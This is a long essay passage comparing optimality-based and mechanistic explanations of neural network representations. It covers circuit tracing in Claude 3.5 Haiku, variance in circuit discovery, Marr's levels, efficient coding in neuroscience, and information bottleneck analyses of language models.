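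To find out, the researchers first needed suitable parts. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. In slightly simplified form, training minimises

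Σ_ℓ |ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ|² + λ × (penalty for active features),

where y_ℓ is the real MLP output at layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is the imitation, and λ controls how strongly training favours having few features active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the texts that activated a feature to work out what it stood for, and grouped related features under labels such as "Texas" or "say Austin".

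Next they linked the features. For one prompt at a time, they held the attention patterns fixed, along with a rescaling step in the model, and added correction terms for whatever the transcoder had failed to imitate. With these fixed, the direct effects of features on one another become linear. A feature s with activation a_s contributes

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

to the input of a later feature t, where w_{s→t} is the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature had activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, for example, it would contribute 3. Adding up all such contributions gives the total input to t.

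Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of these connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold but loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and people have to summarise them by hand.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together these activate the "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step method, a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

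The graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and hardly changed the "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

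They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the model's "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the suppression tests, because damage to almost any important part of a network can remove a correct answer, but few changes would produce the specific wrong answer that the hypothesis predicts. Lindsey and colleagues had also chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

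The method can also find things that nobody thought to look for. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet by rhyming "rabbit" with "grab it", and Lindsey and colleagues expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features affected the last word only if the researchers changed them at the line break. This seems hard to derive from the next-token objective. A researcher with a linear probe could have found it, but only after guessing that the position was worth probing. Lindsey and colleagues saw such features in about half of the poems they studied, and they concede that they didn't register their expectations in advance.

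These are selected successes. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues also tested replacing the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder. On prompts that the original model got right without being very confident, the modified model predicted the same next token half the time. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it shows what information moves between tokens but not why the attention heads move it.

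### Can a huge model have a short explanation?

Some critics think that results like these will never add up to an understanding of a large model. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, they argue, we could probably have built a far simpler model. A short description will also tend to omit rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

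Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's record is poor. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and identified a group of components that explained its behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start from weather systems rather than molecules.

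The argument about size is convincing against attempts to summarise a whole model in a paragraph, but less so against explanations of particular behaviours. A paragraph is enough to explain how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, even if it doesn't explain how the model writes poetry. Sometimes a short description of a part is even good enough to rebuild it. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, cites a 2021 project in which OpenAI researchers worked out how a circuit in an image network detects curves and set out to reimplement the algorithm from scratch in a new network.

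Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's principle that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its safety would need a very precise one. This answers only part of the objection, since a safety guarantee has to cover the rare cases. Lindsey and colleagues themselves say that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, and they call this a conjecture.

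However, the objection doesn't support replacing mechanistic interpretability with optimality explanations. An optimality explanation is usually shorter than a circuit and leaves out more of the rare cases. The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer also relies on recording and changing a network's activations, so it can't replace examining the network's internals.

### Do two searches find the same circuit?

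A more damaging objection is that researchers may not find the same circuit twice. Much of the evidence comes from automated searches, which usually begin with pairs of prompts. To study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, for instance, a researcher might pair "The book on the table" with "The books on the table". A program estimates how much each connection contributes to the model's change of preference from plural to singular verbs. It averages the estimates over many pairs, and the connections with the highest scores become the circuit. To check the result, the researcher freezes all other connections at their values for the altered prompt and calculates

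faithfulness = (change in preference through the circuit) / (change in preference in the full model).

If the full model's preference shifts by 1.3 and the circuit's by 1.04, faithfulness is 0.8. A perfect score is 1.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined why such searches give inconsistent results. One cause is the sample of prompts. When they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, the leading search method found noticeably different circuits across the sets, though a better way of scoring connections often made the circuits more alike. Wording was a harder problem. In GPT-2 Small, circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Training models to use fewer connections did not clearly help. Since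 people can phrase a task in countless ways, the researchers doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers all of them.

Other studies report similar problems. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) warns that the choice of performance measure and cut-off can have the same effect. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the standard methods assume that the model processes every example of a task in the same way. They average over all the examples and return a single circuit without checking this assumption, which may partly explain these changes.

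The size of a circuit's components also affects how well it explains a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits built from large components were consistent across examples of a task, but they were also similar across unrelated tasks because most of them used the same MLP blocks. Circuits built from single neurons differed between tasks, but they also varied from one example to the next. A useful explanation would need to be both consistent across examples and specific to the task.

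These problems don't all count equally against the mechanists. The variation between samples is partly measurement error, which better statistics can reduce, but the effect of wording seems to come from the model itself. If GPT-2 Small really uses different parts for different templates, then it is correct to describe two circuits, and an optimality explanation would have missed this because the best verb is the same in either case. The Dallas graph also contained two routes to one answer, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they investigated.

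Mechanistic explanations are hardest to defend when several fit equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that more than one circuit can reproduce a behaviour without error, and that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. Mechanists often criticise optimality explanations for leaving the details open, as when the symbol probabilities didn't determine which code the sealed box used. Faithfulness scores have the same limitation if several circuits reproduce a behaviour perfectly, because the scores can't distinguish between them.

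Describing mechanisms more abstractly may help. Researchers have found that the algorithm for a task can stay much the same during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change. In Gemma 2B, the circuit for subject-verb agreement is very similar in English and Spanish, and depends on a direction that represents whether the subject is singular or plural. A description of an algorithm's steps may therefore apply to more models and stages of training than a list of the attention heads that perform them.

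### From an effect to a mechanism

Even a reliable intervention can mislead researchers about what a component does. When scientists suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that can function without it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate causal relevance from causal role. The intervention shows that the region matters in some way, but not what it does. A related problem arises in language models, where later components can partly compensate for an attention head that researchers have removed.

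Hu and colleagues want the field to adopt explicit rules for inferring mechanisms from observations. They say researchers should treat their choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and account for how their measurement method affects the result. If researchers find information in a network, they should test whether the network uses it. Once they have identified a part that matters, they should state what operation it performs and derive predictions that a rival account would not make. They then need to establish how the parts depend on one another and which aspects of the mechanism stay the same when conditions change.

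The Dallas explanation does fairly well by these rules. The swap to California tested a specific role for the "Texas" features, and the suppression experiments tested some of the dependencies between groups. The explanation does less well on the final point, because each graph describes a single prompt. Given Wu, Tonin and Cevher's findings about templates, we would want to see the same steps in many other wordings of the question before concluding that this is how the model finds state capitals.

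In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the whole field and judge that methods for explaining models have fallen behind what models can do. They propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, and cite recent calls for such claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Their list of open problems begins with when mechanistic understanding is necessary, and includes incomplete explanations and the difficulty of scaling the methods.

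## The case for keeping both, and how an optimality explanation is tested

On a third view, optimality and mechanistic explanations don't compete, because optimality explanations address why a system has a certain code and mechanistic explanations address how the system produces and uses it. Someone who holds this view can accept most of each side's criticisms of the other and still want both kinds of research. But optimality explanations are easy to construct after the fact, so they need tests of their own.

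### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known version of this view in his book *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels for understanding an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

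Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It adds prices because addition fits what shoppers and shops expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items shouldn't matter, and paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together. None of this depends on the machine, which could store numbers in decimal or binary and run on gears or transistors. A repairer needs the rules of addition to know that a total is wrong, but has to examine the machine to find out which gear has jammed.

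Marr put representation at the middle of his three levels of analysis, together with the algorithm. The level above covers the reasons for a computation, and those reasons are usually compatible with more than one representation. For example, prices can be added in decimal or binary. Deriving a representation from a task therefore requires further assumptions about how the system can store and read information, and much of the argument over optimality explanations concerns those assumptions.

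### Explaining a computation that many circuits perform

In 2014 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that neuroscientists sometimes explain a neural response well without describing its mechanism. Barberis (2017), in *Mechanism, Explanatory Pluralism and Efficient Coding Explanation in Neuroscience*, sets out her main example, which is normalisation. A neuron that normalises divides its own response by a term that reflects the activity of its neighbours. In a simple version,

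response = drive / (c + total drive of the pool),

where the drive is the input that a neuron receives from the stimulus, the pool is the group of neurons that includes it, and c is a constant. Let c be 10, and let the pool consist of two neurons with drives of 8 and 2. Their responses are 0.4 and 0.1. If a stronger contrast multiplies both drives by ten, the responses become 0.73 and 0.18. They stay below the ceiling of 1, and their ratio is still four to one, so the pair can signal the orientation of an edge equally well in faint and in vivid images.

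In normalisation, the average activity of a population of neurons scales down each neuron's response. Neuroscientists have reported it in several sensory systems and many brain regions, and different circuits carry it out. Some weaken the signals at synapses, while others use shunting inhibition, which reduces a cell's response by letting current leak out. Chirimuuta concluded that the details of any one circuit do little to explain why normalisation is so common. Efficient coding explains it, because neurons with a limited range can often transmit more information with normalisation.

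*Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects this argument, holding that it is a mistake to infer from the variety of circuits that modelling them has little explanatory value. One reason to agree is that anyone who wants to predict how a drug that blocks shunting inhibition will affect vision has to know which regions use shunting inhibition to normalise. Knowing the general benefit of normalisation won't tell them which regions the drug will disrupt, because that benefit is the same everywhere.

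Barberis defends efficient coding explanations differently. Mechanists such as Craver see neuroscience as a joint effort to narrow down the possible mechanisms, with each field finding causes that rule some out. Barberis points out that pluralists who say every explanation cites causes have already accepted this picture. Chirimuuta was such a pluralist in 2014. She counted efficient coding explanations as causal because they show how a code would differ if its inputs or task were different, but she later changed her mind.

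Barberis agrees with her later view and compares these explanations to the puzzle of the Königsberg bridges. Nobody could walk through the city crossing each bridge exactly once, because too many of its land areas had an odd number of bridges. This explains every failed attempt and shows that one more bridge would have made the walk possible. But the number of bridges didn't physically act on any walker. In the same way, a trade-off between speed and accuracy may explain the path of an eye movement without being an event in the brain that moves the eye.

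Barberis concludes from this that efficient coding contributes to explanations without placing any causal constraint on the possible mechanisms. That seems right about what the explanation cites, but researchers can still use it to rule out mechanisms. If a cell in the fly's eye is close to the optimum, any model of its circuit that produces a straight response curve is wrong. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* recommends using optimality in roughly this way. Experimenters can now measure far more features of a visual circuit than they can interpret, and it is hard to tell which ones matter for a given task. If researchers optimise a model to estimate velocity and it develops the same inhibition found between neighbouring photoreceptors in the animal, they have a reason to think that the inhibition helps the animal to estimate velocity. They still need an experiment on the animal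 to confirm it.

### What theory and circuit research can offer each other

For artificial networks, the most detailed proposal for cooperation comes from Simon and colleagues, who compare their scheme to Marr's levels. Their planned theory of training corresponds roughly to the physical implementation, mechanistic interpretability to the algorithm, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to what the system computes. In neuroscience, optimality explanations belong at the top of Marr's scheme, the level of what the system computes. Simon and colleagues put their theory at the bottom because it concerns how training arrives at a set of weights, not which weights would be best. If the theory succeeds, we could use it to predict when a network will reach an optimum and when it will stop short, whereas an optimality explanation has to assume that the network reaches one.

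Simon and colleagues expect the theory to help interpretability researchers in two ways. First, it might show when the assumptions behind the search for circuits hold. These assumptions are that features correspond to directions, that circuits occupy identifiable subsets of a network's components, that only a small fraction of inputs involve any given feature, and that simple mechanisms combine into complex ones. Second, the theory might explain how mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues compare this to the role of evolution in biology, where knowing the process that produced an organ makes the organ easier to understand.

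Interpretability research gives theorists specific findings to explain. For example, after researchers identified induction heads, theorists worked on how training produces them. Simon and colleagues admit that a theory of training will be too low-level to settle what a feature means, and they ask sceptics to try writing down a function that tells dogs from cats given only the pixel values. They also describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative.

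So far, the help seems to have gone mostly from interpretability to theory. Simon and colleagues list several discoveries about circuits and features that have already prompted theoretical work, but they describe most of what theory could do for interpretability as an opportunity. They also find it plausible that networks learn by compressing their data, but say that how the architecture and training process produce this compression still has to be worked out.

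### The just-so objection

Biologists had a similar argument about adaptation. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, published by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin in 1979, attacked the habit of explaining every trait as an adaptation. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome on rounded arches has them, but in St Mark's Basilica in Venice they hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's purpose failed, biologists tended to replace it with another instead of asking whether the trait had a purpose at all. Critics call such explanations just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got features such as the leopard's spots.

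Psychologists raised the objection to Bayesian models, which treat perception and reasoning as nearly ideal inference from uncertain evidence. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that much of this work neglected mechanisms and paid too little attention to the environments people face. They wanted researchers to combine Bayesian and mechanistic models. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that modellers can adjust the assumed probabilities and the penalties for errors until almost any behaviour looks optimal, and that they rarely check whether a non-Bayesian model would fit equally well.

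Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in the same year that the critics had misunderstood the aim. They described Bayesian modelling as a framework for building theories, in which researchers test particular models rather than the framework itself. They added that using the framework doesn't commit anyone to the view that people are optimal. This is a fair defence of Bayesian psychology, but the second point doesn't help someone who explains a representation by its optimality, because they do have to claim that the system is close to the optimum. The first point works only if researchers commit themselves to a particular model before they see how well it fits.

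Neural networks brought a new version of the problem. Grid cells are neurons in mammals' brains that each fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a triangular lattice. Several teams trained networks to track their position from their own movements, found units that resembled grid cells, and suggested that the lattice is a good solution for navigation. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different design choices. Most of the networks learned to track position, but only about a tenth of those developed anything like grid cells. Whether they did depended heavily on details such as how the researchers encoded position in the network's target output, a choice that the task of navigation doesn't dictate.

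Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had trained some of the earlier networks, replied that their theory had already predicted which encodings would lead to a lattice. If so, the theory explains the grid cells in those networks as a result of the task together with a particular encoding of the output. This is a much narrower result than showing that navigation itself favours grid cells.

### Two objectives, two best codes

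A calculation shows how much depends on the choice of objective. When numbers from 1 to 1000 occur with probability p(n) proportional to 1/n, the coordinate φ that conveys the most information is logarithmic. Suppose that we instead want to keep the average squared error small. Any readout of the coordinate has a small random error of constant size, and this becomes an error in n that is inversely proportional to the slope φ′(n). The best code therefore minimises

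∫ p(n)/φ′(n)² dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1.

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero at every n gives 2p(n)/φ′(n)³ = λ, so the slope is proportional to the cube root of p(n) instead of to p(n) itself. Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, derive a general formula that yields both rules. Here the slope is proportional to n^(−1/3), and adding it up from 1 gives

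φ(n) = (n^(2/3) − 1)/99.

| Number | Most information | Smallest squared error | Smallest squared percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The code with the smallest squared error gives almost four fifths of its range to numbers above 100, because readouts there can be off by many units. The best code depends on the constraint as well as the objective. Ganguli and Simoncelli used a similar objective for a population of cells and obtained the square root of p instead of the cube root, because their cells share a limited number of spikes and can adjust both how strongly they respond and how densely they cover each value.

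The last column of the table shows the opposite problem. If the goal is to minimise percentage error, we divide each error by n before squaring it. The slope is then proportional to the cube root of p(n)/n², which is 1/n, so the best code is again logarithmic. A researcher who found logarithmic spacing in a network therefore couldn't tell whether it came from maximising information or from keeping percentage errors small.

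This problem affects even the classic experiment on the fly's eye. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) reanalysed Laughlin's data using a family of losses, each of which is the average size of the error raised to some power. As the power approaches zero, the best code approaches the one that maximises information. A power of one half fitted the cell's response curve better than maximising information did, reducing the typical discrepancy from 0.051 to 0.015 of the response range.

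The two predicted curves look similar, but the predictions differ more clearly in how often the cell should use each response level. A cell that maximises information in this setting uses every level equally often. Laughlin's cell uses intermediate levels more often than extreme ones, as one would expect if large errors do more harm than small ones.

Some improvement over Laughlin's prediction is unsurprising, because Park and Pillow chose the power that best fitted ten data points, whereas his prediction had nothing to adjust. In support of their result, they cite Schaffner and colleagues, who separately worked out which code earns the most reward over repeated choices between two stimuli and arrived at the same solution. But when Park and Pillow applied a similar analysis to H1, a fly neuron that responds to motion, the best power was 5.75 or 8.5, depending on the distribution of movements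 they assumed. They don't claim that these powers reveal what the neuron's code is for, and they acknowledge that several combinations of loss and constraint can make the same code optimal. They also say that their result for Laughlin's cell would have been different if they had measured light on another scale.

The response of Laughlin's cell still closely follows the statistics of natural scenes, but the textbook explanation that the cell maximises information has become less certain.

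### How much of a network's objective is known

Defenders of optimality explanations can reply that networks differ from flies because engineers wrote down a language model's loss. This is an advantage, since a researcher who starts from the next-token loss can't switch to a different loss after seeing the activations.

Because that loss has no term for the internal codes, we also needed an objective for the coordinate, a limited range and a source of error in the readout to derive a curve for numbers. A transformer in ordinary use adds no random noise to its activations, so apart from rounding, every increasing curve would preserve the number exactly and none would convey more information than another. The logarithmic curve is best only if something limits how finely later layers can distinguish nearby values.

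Plausible candidates for such a limit include interference from overlapping features, the number of dimensions and the penalty on large weights. Engineers know the last two exactly. Researchers would have to measure the interference and the precision with which later layers read a feature, but they usually assume these values instead. A researcher who can choose them after seeing the activations has much of the freedom that Bowers and Davis complained about.

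Training can also favour some solutions for reasons that don't appear in the loss. Simon and colleagues report that in the simplest kind of training, the step size acts roughly like a penalty on sharply curved regions of the loss, and so favours weights that can change a little without raising the loss much. Many researchers believe training favours simple functions more generally, but nobody has established what "simple" means here. Possible measures include the size of the weights, the size of the smallest circuit and the length of the shortest program, and each could lead to a different optimum.

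### Measuring how optimal a system is

Even with a settled objective, a real system will rarely match the optimum exactly, and a researcher has to decide how close is close enough. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, turn this into a statistical question. They give every possible setting θ of a system's parameters a utility U(θ), which measures how well that setting serves the proposed objective, and consider the family of distributions

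P(θ) ∝ exp(β U(θ)).

At β = 0, every setting is equally probable. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the settings with the highest utility, until only the optimum is left. The test compares the hypothesis that β is zero, meaning that nothing has optimised the system for this objective, with the hypothesis that β is positive. If the measurements are precise, the test simplifies to drawing many random settings, calculating their utilities, and checking whether the real system has a higher utility than 95 per cent of them.

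A system can pass this test and still be far from the best, so Młynarski and colleagues also calculate a normalised utility,

(U_system − U_random) / (U_best − U_random),

where U_random is the average over random settings. If random settings average 2 and the best possible value is 10, a system with utility 8 scores 0.75.

Młynarski and colleagues applied the method to 250 neurons from the primary visual cortex of macaques, using Olshausen and Field's objective of sparse responses to natural images. The settings were the cells' receptive fields, the patterns of light and dark to which each cell responds. 204 of the cells passed the test when compared with a million random patterns, and the population as a whole scored 0.69. When the researchers divided the cells into three groups, 135 cells scored 0.94, 95 scored 0.52, and 20 scored about zero. Some of these cells may serve another objective,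 or they may belong to a population that is optimal as a whole although its individual cells are not.

Młynarski and colleagues' analysis of 117 cells from the rat retina is more convincing because it compares two objectives. One was predictive coding, in which a cell signals only the part of the current light level that earlier levels did not predict. The other was to convey as much information as possible about the current light level. The cells scored 0.85 for predictive coding. For the other objective, the estimate of β was negative, meaning the cells did worse than random settings would. To get the score of 0.85, the researchers took each cell's timescale from the data instead of predicting it. When they compared the cells with the best filter of any timescale, the score fell to 0.74.

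Researchers often adjust an unknown constraint by hand until the theory seems to match the data. Młynarski and colleagues object that this can amount to uncontrolled overfitting. Their method estimates the constraint and the degree of optimality together and reports the uncertainty in both. The method can't protect against a poor choice of utility function, and they warn that a more flexible utility function makes it easier to call a system optimal.

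Random settings are also a weak baseline. A random grid of pixels looks like static, and many orderly patterns might do better than static on natural images for reasons unrelated to sparse coding. For a neural network, an untrained copy with the same architecture is a more demanding baseline. In Passi and colleagues' study of vision, people scored above chance even with the untrained network, so part of the trained network's score did not depend on learning.

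Some tests can refute optimality but can't establish it. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues, 2018) considers a device that watches evidence arrive and decides between two possibilities, such as whether or not there is an obstacle on the road. If evidence arrives continuously and the device decides as fast as its required reliability allows, then once you know the decision, the time it took gives no further information about which possibility is true. Researchers can check this from the device's decisions, their timing and the correct answers, without examining its internal workings. But a device that makes each decision optimally and then waits a second before announcing it also passes, even though it is slower than necessary.

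### Changing the data

When two objectives predict the same code, researchers can try to distinguish them by changing the inputs. For example, maximising information and minimising squared percentage error predict the same code for the original text, with 100 at 0.67 of the range. Retraining a single network on text in which all numbers from 1 to 1000 are equally common could distinguish the two. A code that maximises information would then space the numbers evenly and move 100 to 0.10. A code that minimises squared percentage error would have a slope proportional to n^(−2/3) and move 100 only to 0.40.

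Rast and Drugowitsch develop this idea for neurons that adapt quickly to new stimuli. They show that, among the objectives they consider, only the one that approximates maximising information keeps the distribution of responses the same, apart from the system's built-in differences in sensitivity, when the distribution of stimuli changes. Their method can also detect constraints. When all stimuli are equally common, the responses should be spread evenly under any objective unless something limits the cell's activity, so an uneven spread is a sign of a constraint.

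They cite experiments on the fly's H1 neuron as evidence that it maximises information. When the range of motion became wider or narrower, the neuron's response curve stretched or shrank to match. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the stimuli followed a bell curve, and if only the width of a bell curve changes, the code that minimises squared error stretches or shrinks in the same way. To tell these objectives apart, an experimenter has to change the shape of the distribution, as in the example with numbers. The experiments therefore don't conflict with Park and Pillow's finding that another objective fits H1 better.

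Such experiments on a fly can only reveal adaptation within its lifetime, but a researcher can change a small neural network's training data and retrain it from scratch. Doing this with a large language model is very expensive.

### Tests for an optimality explanation

These arguments suggest five tests for the claim that a network has a certain representation because it is optimal.

- Before looking at the activations, the researcher should state the objective, the constraints, the relevant statistics of the data and the scale on which errors count. Anything estimated from the activations is a fitted quantity, and the explanation gets no credit for predicting it.
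- The researcher should calculate what rival objectives predict and measure how well each fits. A logarithmic code for numbers can't favour maximum information over small percentage errors if both predict it.
- The same analysis of an untrained network should give a clearly worse match. Otherwise the architecture or the method of analysis may have produced the pattern.
- When the data change, the representation in a newly trained network should change as the explanation predicts. The change has to be one for which the rival objectives make different predictions.
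- An intervention should show that the network uses the representation. If numbers lie along a curve, for example, moving an activation from the position of 10 to the position of 100 should make the model continue as though the text had contained 100. A representation could pass the other four tests even if every later layer ignored it.

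## Do language models compress their data as well as information theory allows?

The most ambitious optimality explanation of language models treats the whole network as a code. A model is trained on far more text than it can store, so it can keep only some of the information. Information bottleneck theory defines which information is best to keep. If trained models keep that information, one principle would explain something about every representation in the network without anyone having to trace a circuit.

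### Keeping only what predicts

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000. Let X be an input, Y the target that we want to predict from it, and Z the representation of X. The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The first term is the number of bits Z carries about the input, and the second is the number it carries about the target. The positive number β sets the weight of the second term. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies the objective to language models by taking X to be the text so far and Y the next token. The smaller β is, the more the objective favours a short summary of the text over keeping predictive information.

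Suppose the input is a picture of a red square, a red circle, a blue square or a blue circle, each equally likely, and the target is the colour. The input has two bits of entropy and the target has one.

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) | Objective for β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour, but only half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
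| Nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Keeping only the colour gives the lowest value whenever β is above 1, and keeping nothing is best when β is below 1. Copying the whole input is never best, because the bit about shape adds to the first term and predicts nothing. The ratio of the two quantities measures what share of the bits in Z is useful, but not how well Z predicts, since a representation that loses the colour half the time also has a ratio of 1.

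In this example, Z can't carry more information about the colour than it carries about the picture, because all its information about the colour came from the picture. Researchers often plot I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis of a graph and I(Y;Z) on the vertical axis. No representation that gets all its information from X can lie above the diagonal.

### Two phases of training, and a dispute about measurement

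Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the theory to neural networks in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015). In a simple network, each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so later layers can't recover information that an earlier one loses. They proposed comparing every layer with the theoretical optimum, and argued that a network must compress its input to generalise from limited data. They wrote that there was no reason to believe the training algorithms of the time would reach the optimum.

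In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks learning a simple classification task went through two phases. In the first, I(Y;Z) rose as the network fitted the data. In the second, which took much longer, I(X;Z) fell as the network compressed its input. Several groups then failed to find the second phase or disputed its importance. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trace part of the dispute in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Saxe and colleagues found no compression in ReLU networks, but Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress if the task includes irrelevant information. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that networks can generalise without compressing.

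Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers estimate mutual information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into bins and treated all activations in a bin as identical. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide and the neuron's output can't exceed 1. Early in training, two inputs might produce activations of 0.35 and 0.62, which fall into different bins. If the weights then grow, the same inputs might produce 0.97 and 0.99, which share a bin. The measured information falls even though the network still gives the two inputs different activations. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its activations needn't bunch together this way. Spiridonov and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Geiger, which found that the choice of estimator profoundly affects the results.

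In nine image networks, Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well they could reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In most of the networks, the share of the variation they could recover fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last. But layers with random weights lose information too, and the difference between trained and random layers was not consistent across networks. A loss of information through the layers therefore does not by itself show that training taught the network to compress.

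Language models may not compress at all in the strict sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer almost certainly gives any two different prompts different final vectors, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The proof treats the vectors as smooth functions of the weights and shows that two prompts can share a vector only for a negligibly small set of weights, which random initialisation almost certainly avoids and gradient descent does not enter. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models, and they reconstructed exact prompts from activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the theorem.

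If the vector identifies the prompt, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) are both as large as they can be at every stage of training. Any compression that researchers measure in such a model must therefore come from treating nearby vectors as the same. That can be reasonable, because later layers may not be able to tell nearby vectors apart either. But the amount of compression then depends on the chosen precision, and researchers need some reason to think that this precision is similar to the precision with which later layers distinguish vectors.

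### Measuring a whole language model

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to large language models and concludes that training leaves them "optimally compressed for next-sequence prediction". Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, argues that large distributed systems are difficult to understand from their parts alone, and contrasts the paper's approach with the usual study of individual heads, layers and subspaces. The essay comes closer than most work in the field to claiming that optimality-based explanations can replace mechanistic interpretability.

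The binning method would need far too much memory for a large model, so Conklin and colleagues used an estimator from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and record the vector at every layer and token position.
2. Scale each vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its length.
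3. Pick 100 reference points at random on the surface of the sphere that contains all vectors of length 1.
4. For each vector, calculate the cosine of its angle to every reference point, divide by a constant called the temperature and apply the softmax function. This gives 100 weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the nearest points.
5. Average the weights over all the vectors in a layer and calculate the entropy of the result. Divide it by log 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average over the layers.

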